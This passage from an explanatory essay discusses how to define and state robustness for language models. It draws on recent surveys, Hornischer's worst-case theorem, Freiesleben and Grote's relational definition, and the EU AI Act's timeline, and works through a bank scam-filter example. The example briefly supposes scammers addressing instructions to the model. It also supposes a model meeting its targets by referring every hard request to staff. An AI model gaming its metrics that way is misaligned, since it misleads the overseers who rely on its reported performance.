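Which changes are irrelevant depends on the task. Correcting a customer's spelling makes no difference to a theft report, but it matters if the customer wants the text proofread. Replacing "Lisbon" with "Porto" shouldn't affect the decision to block a card, but it should change a travel plan. Developers of a rule-based system for one task can list the irrelevant changes once, whereas for a general-purpose model the list depends on the request.

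Two 2025 surveys define robustness specifically for language models, but this distinction is a problem for both definitions. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe robustness as the degree to which an output "remains stable or correct" when the input changes or comes from a new distribution. The "or" makes the definition unclear when an output meets only one of these conditions. For example, a model that still names the former prime minister after an election is stable but no longer correct.

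Kumar and Mishra's fuller working definition also covers factuality, safety and fairness, and they list seven dimensions, from resistance to attacks to tolerance of typos. No single number could represent all seven. They warn that enforcing consistency too rigidly could make a model worse at adapting to new inputs, and that training for fairness may reduce performance on unfamiliar data. They also note that the lack of a standard definition makes studies hard to compare.

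Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, give a formula. Slightly simplified, a robust model is one whose parameters minimise the worst value, over all allowed changes, of

L(f(x), y) + α L(f(x′), y′) + β d(x, x′).

The first two terms are the losses on the original and the changed input. The last term measures how much the model's results on the two inputs differ, and α and β set the weights. The formula usefully allows the correct answer to change from y to y′, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate requirement called reliability.

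The published notation does not specify whether d, in the consistency term, compares the model's answers or their losses. If it compares answers, the term penalizes a model that correctly stops blocking the card. A developer could avoid this by setting β to zero whenever y′ differs from y, but would first have to know which changes to the input change the correct answer.

For out-of-distribution inputs, Zhang and colleagues accept either the correct answer or "NotKnown", as long as the new distribution is within a distance η of the original one. Allowing a model to decline is sensible, but a model that always declined would meet this condition, so the definition needs a minimum coverage, as selective risk does. The definition also requires measuring a distance from training data that most developers don't disclose.

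### What an average can hide

Another option is to name some changes and report average performance across them. For example, a tester could write ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 questions and find that the model answers 97% of the 10,000 prompts correctly. The 300 errors could fall in very different ways:

| How the errors fall | Questions with all ten answers right | Questions right after a majority vote over the ten |
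|---|---|---|
| 30 questions wrong under every wording | 97% | 97% |
| Errors independent of each other | about 74% | nearly 100% |
| 300 questions wrong under one wording each | 70% | 100% |

If errors are independent, the chance of right answers to all ten wordings is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. A customer who asks one question once has a 97% chance of a right answer in every row of the table. An attacker who can try all ten wordings finds an error on 3% of questions in the first row and 30% in the last.

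The two patterns of error also need different remedies. A majority vote removes almost all independent errors but no clustered ones. Correcting clustered errors requires better knowledge of 30 particular questions. Real models fall between these patterns, as Hua and colleagues found with their prompt templates. A tester should therefore publish both the average accuracy and the share of questions the model answers correctly every time.

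Averages over people can hide just as much. If 95% of customers write in standard English and get the right answer 98% of the time, and 5% write in dialect and get it 78% of the time, the average is again 97%. One solution is to report the result for the worst group. Zhao points out that this only helps groups that somebody has thought to label, and that a broad group can still contain a smaller one with worse results.

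Very small groups create the opposite problem. Suppose a tester divides customers into 50 groups with 20 test messages each, and the model's true accuracy is 97% in every group. The lowest-scoring group will more likely than not score 85% or less by chance.

### The limits of worst-case definitions

The worst-case risk used for adversarial inputs can also serve as a general definition of robustness. A common version requires the same output for every input within a fixed distance of the original.

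Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that this requirement is too strong if it applies everywhere. The bank's rules, for example, treat an £800 purchase in an unexpected location as suspicious. If a change of £1 must never alter a decision, a £799 purchase there must also be suspicious, and so must one of £798, and so on down to £1. Only rules that treat every amount the same meet the requirement.

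The theorem covers any system and any notion of similarity. If small steps connect all possible inputs, a behaviour that must stay the same across every small step occurs on all inputs or on none. Hornischer notes that for a language model, "similar" might mean synonymous, but near-synonyms also form chains. Each of these sentences is close in meaning to the next: "The tenant must leave", "the tenant has to leave", "the tenant ought to leave", "the tenant might want to leave". A model that had to treat each neighbouring pair alike would have to treat the first sentence, an order, the same way as the last, a suggestion.

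The result is harmless where the classes are far apart, because no chain of small steps connects them. It matters for tasks with borderline cases, which include most legal and medical tasks. It also shows that only changes that preserve the right answer should be allowed, and limiting changes to a fixed distance can't guarantee that.

Hornischer considers two weaker definitions. One requires only that each input have some margin of safety, however small. The bank's £500 limit passes, since a purchase of £500.01 stays suspicious if the amount drops by less than a penny. Almost any neural network that reports a stop sign whenever its computed probability exceeds 0.9 also passes, regardless of its training, so this definition would count networks as robust even if a small sticker can fool them.

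The other definition is probabilistic. A behaviour is robust if it occurs in more than a set share of similar inputs, or of repeated answers to the same prompt. This suits language models because their answers vary, but it no longer guarantees anything about an individual answer. If 95% of a model's replies give the right drug dose, the behaviour is robust at a threshold of 90%, but a patient could still receive one of the 5% that are wrong. Hornischer calls the approach a promising start, which seems fair for ordinary use, but it is much less reassuring when someone is deliberately trying to elicit the wrong replies.

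### Robustness relative to a target and a change

Freiesleben and Grote avoid looking for one correct measure. They define robustness as a relation with four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to that modifier, and a tolerance for how much the target may move. In symbols, T is robust to M if

d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α for every m in the domain D.

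Suppose a program detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays from one hospital machine with 92% accuracy. The target is its accuracy, the modifier is the X-ray machine, the domain is the hospital's five other machines, and the tolerance is three percentage points. If the program scores 91%, 90%, 92%, 89% and 88% on them, its average loss is two points, but it isn't robust because its four-point loss on the last machine exceeds the tolerance. This is true however rarely the hospital uses that machine. To take frequency of use into account, the hospital also needs an estimate of expected performance.

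If the formula is taken literally, a program that became five points more accurate would also fail, because d measures change in either direction. For accuracy, counting only losses makes more sense.

Because no model withstands every possible change, Freiesleben and Grote insist on defining robustness over a limited domain of changes. They also object to the term "out-of-distribution generalisation", which doesn't specify the new distribution, the acceptable drop in performance, or whether the model must first do well on familiar data. They think it must, because robustness is relative to a starting point.

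The drawback of this flexibility is that the definition doesn't specify which target or domain to choose. A developer could pick changes so mild that every model passes. Zhao describes the same choice for families of test conditions, where no system can succeed if the family is too wide, and the shift that matters is left out if it is too narrow. Readers of a robustness claim therefore have to judge the domain, which they can do only if the developer states it.

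### Standards and the EU AI Act

International standards are less specific. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* quotes an ISO/IEC standard that defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain" its performance. The EU version uses the phrase "under any circumstances", which puts no limit on the domain. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the more realistic "under a variety of circumstances" in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. It adds that a system should limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. This is useful because it covers cases where performance can't be maintained.

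The EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be robust. These systems include programs that sort job applications, score creditworthiness or serve as safety components in robot-assisted surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. *Article 15* of the act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Developers must state the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. These provisions set no numerical thresholds and leave measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

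According to its preamble, the Act covers rule-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, as MYCIN did, but not those that only carry out rules people have defined.

Article 55 requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". This testing is meant to find and reduce large-scale dangers, so a model could pass it and still be unreliable at reading a bank's letters.

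The EU has since postponed part of the Act. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records the amending law of 8 July 2026, which took effect on 27 July according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Rules | Apply from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including adversarial testing | 2 August 2025 | None |
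| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, but it covers quality management. European Parliament Research reports that the others are still in development and that the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

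A developer of a high-risk system therefore knows when the duty begins but not yet what level of robustness will count as "appropriate" or how to measure it.

### What a robustness claim should state

Until such standards exist, developers and customers can write more precise claims themselves. Freiesleben and Grote's four parts are a good basis. A claim about a deployed system should also include the system's version, its starting performance, how many attempts an adversary gets, and what the system does when its confidence is low.

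Suppose a bank lets customers request money from each other with a short message, and wants a program to block scams. It compares a set of phrase rules with a language model. All the figures below are invented:

| Part of the claim | Phrase rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Rules, version 12 | Model release of 3 November, prompt version 5, one answer per request |
| Task | Block scam requests in English, as judged by the bank's staff | The same |
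| Starting performance | Blocks 80% of scams and 0.1% of honest requests | Blocks 95% of scams and 0.5% of honest requests |
| Range of changes | Requests from all customers over the next three months | The same |
| Tolerated loss | Blocks at least 60% of scams and at most 0.2% of honest requests | Blocks at least 91% of scams and at most 1% of honest requests |
| Adversary and attempts | Scammer who hasn't seen the rules; with 20 attempts, at most 70% get a request through | Scammer who may address instructions to the model; with 20 attempts, at most 40% get a request through |
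| When unsure | Allows the request and records that no rule matched | Holds the request for staff, for at most 2% of requests |

The language model's performance figures cover only the requests it decides itself, so without the 2% limit on referrals, it could meet its targets by sending every difficult request to staff.

If both claims are true, the language model will block more scams than the rules even if its performance drops as much as the claim allows. But it may also block five times as many honest requests. Out of a million honest requests a month, that would be up to 10,000 blocked by the model and 2,000 by the rules. Calling one program "more robust" wouldn't settle the bank's choice, which depends on how much harm blocking an honest request does compared with a successful scam.

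The bank can also guarantee without testing that a change will never alter the rules' decision unless it affects the phrases and links they check for. It can't make a similar guarantee for the language model. However, the claim about adversaries no longer holds for the rules once a scammer has seen them.

Claims in this form are useful because a test can show that they are false. To check whether the model still blocks 91% of scams, the bank needs a large enough sample of scams. If it tests only 100 and the model blocks 95, the margin of error is about four percentage points, as large as the tolerated loss. With 2,000 scams and the same block rate, the margin is about one point.

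The claims also need an end date, because a system can change the conditions it works under. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that estimates the risk of lending to each applicant. It treats groups fairly at first, but within months the more privileged applicants learn how to get a better result. Scammers would adapt to the bank's filter in the same way. The bank should repeat its tests after three months, or sooner if the supplier updates the model, someone edits the rules, or scammers start opening new accounts to get more than 20 attempts.

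### Can a list of tasks cover a general-purpose model?

A critic could object that such claims are too narrow for a general-purpose model, because the bank's table covers one task and people keep finding new ones. Even 10,000 tables would leave out most of what a model might do next year, including the unfamiliar uses where robustness matters most.

One reply is that robustness should be claimed for a particular use of a model, not for the model itself. A bank using a model, for example, knows its task, its customers and the consequences of mistakes, while the model's developer doesn't. The AI Act similarly regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. This approach works well for a company that builds a product on a model, but it doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, because nobody has defined that use in advance.

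A chatbot developer can draw a random sample of real uses of the model. If the model performs acceptably in all of 100 randomly chosen uses, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 3% of all uses. This covers tasks nobody had listed, as long as they occur in the sample. But 3% of a million uses a day is still 30,000, and a rare, dangerous task may not appear among the 100. The estimate also applies only to current users, and the models that Seegmiller and Preum tested did much worse when the type of user changed.

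Good results on a varied set of tasks are reasonable evidence that a model will do well on similar tasks, but weak evidence that it will handle a different kind of change. There is some evidence that robustness is a general trait, since more accurate models tend to be more accurate on shifted data too. But resistance to attacks is only weakly related to robustness under natural shifts, and models that handle new names can still fail when familiar symbols change their meaning.

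Some claims don't require a list of tasks because they concern what a system must never do. The program that pays only approved accounts, for example, enforces that limit whether the model is summarising letters or planning a holiday. Adversarial testers for systemic risk also start from possible harms and look for any prompt that leads to them. Such claims can cover uses that nobody has thought of, but they don't establish whether the model does those tasks well, so a hospital that wants to use the model to calculate drug doses still has to test it on that task.
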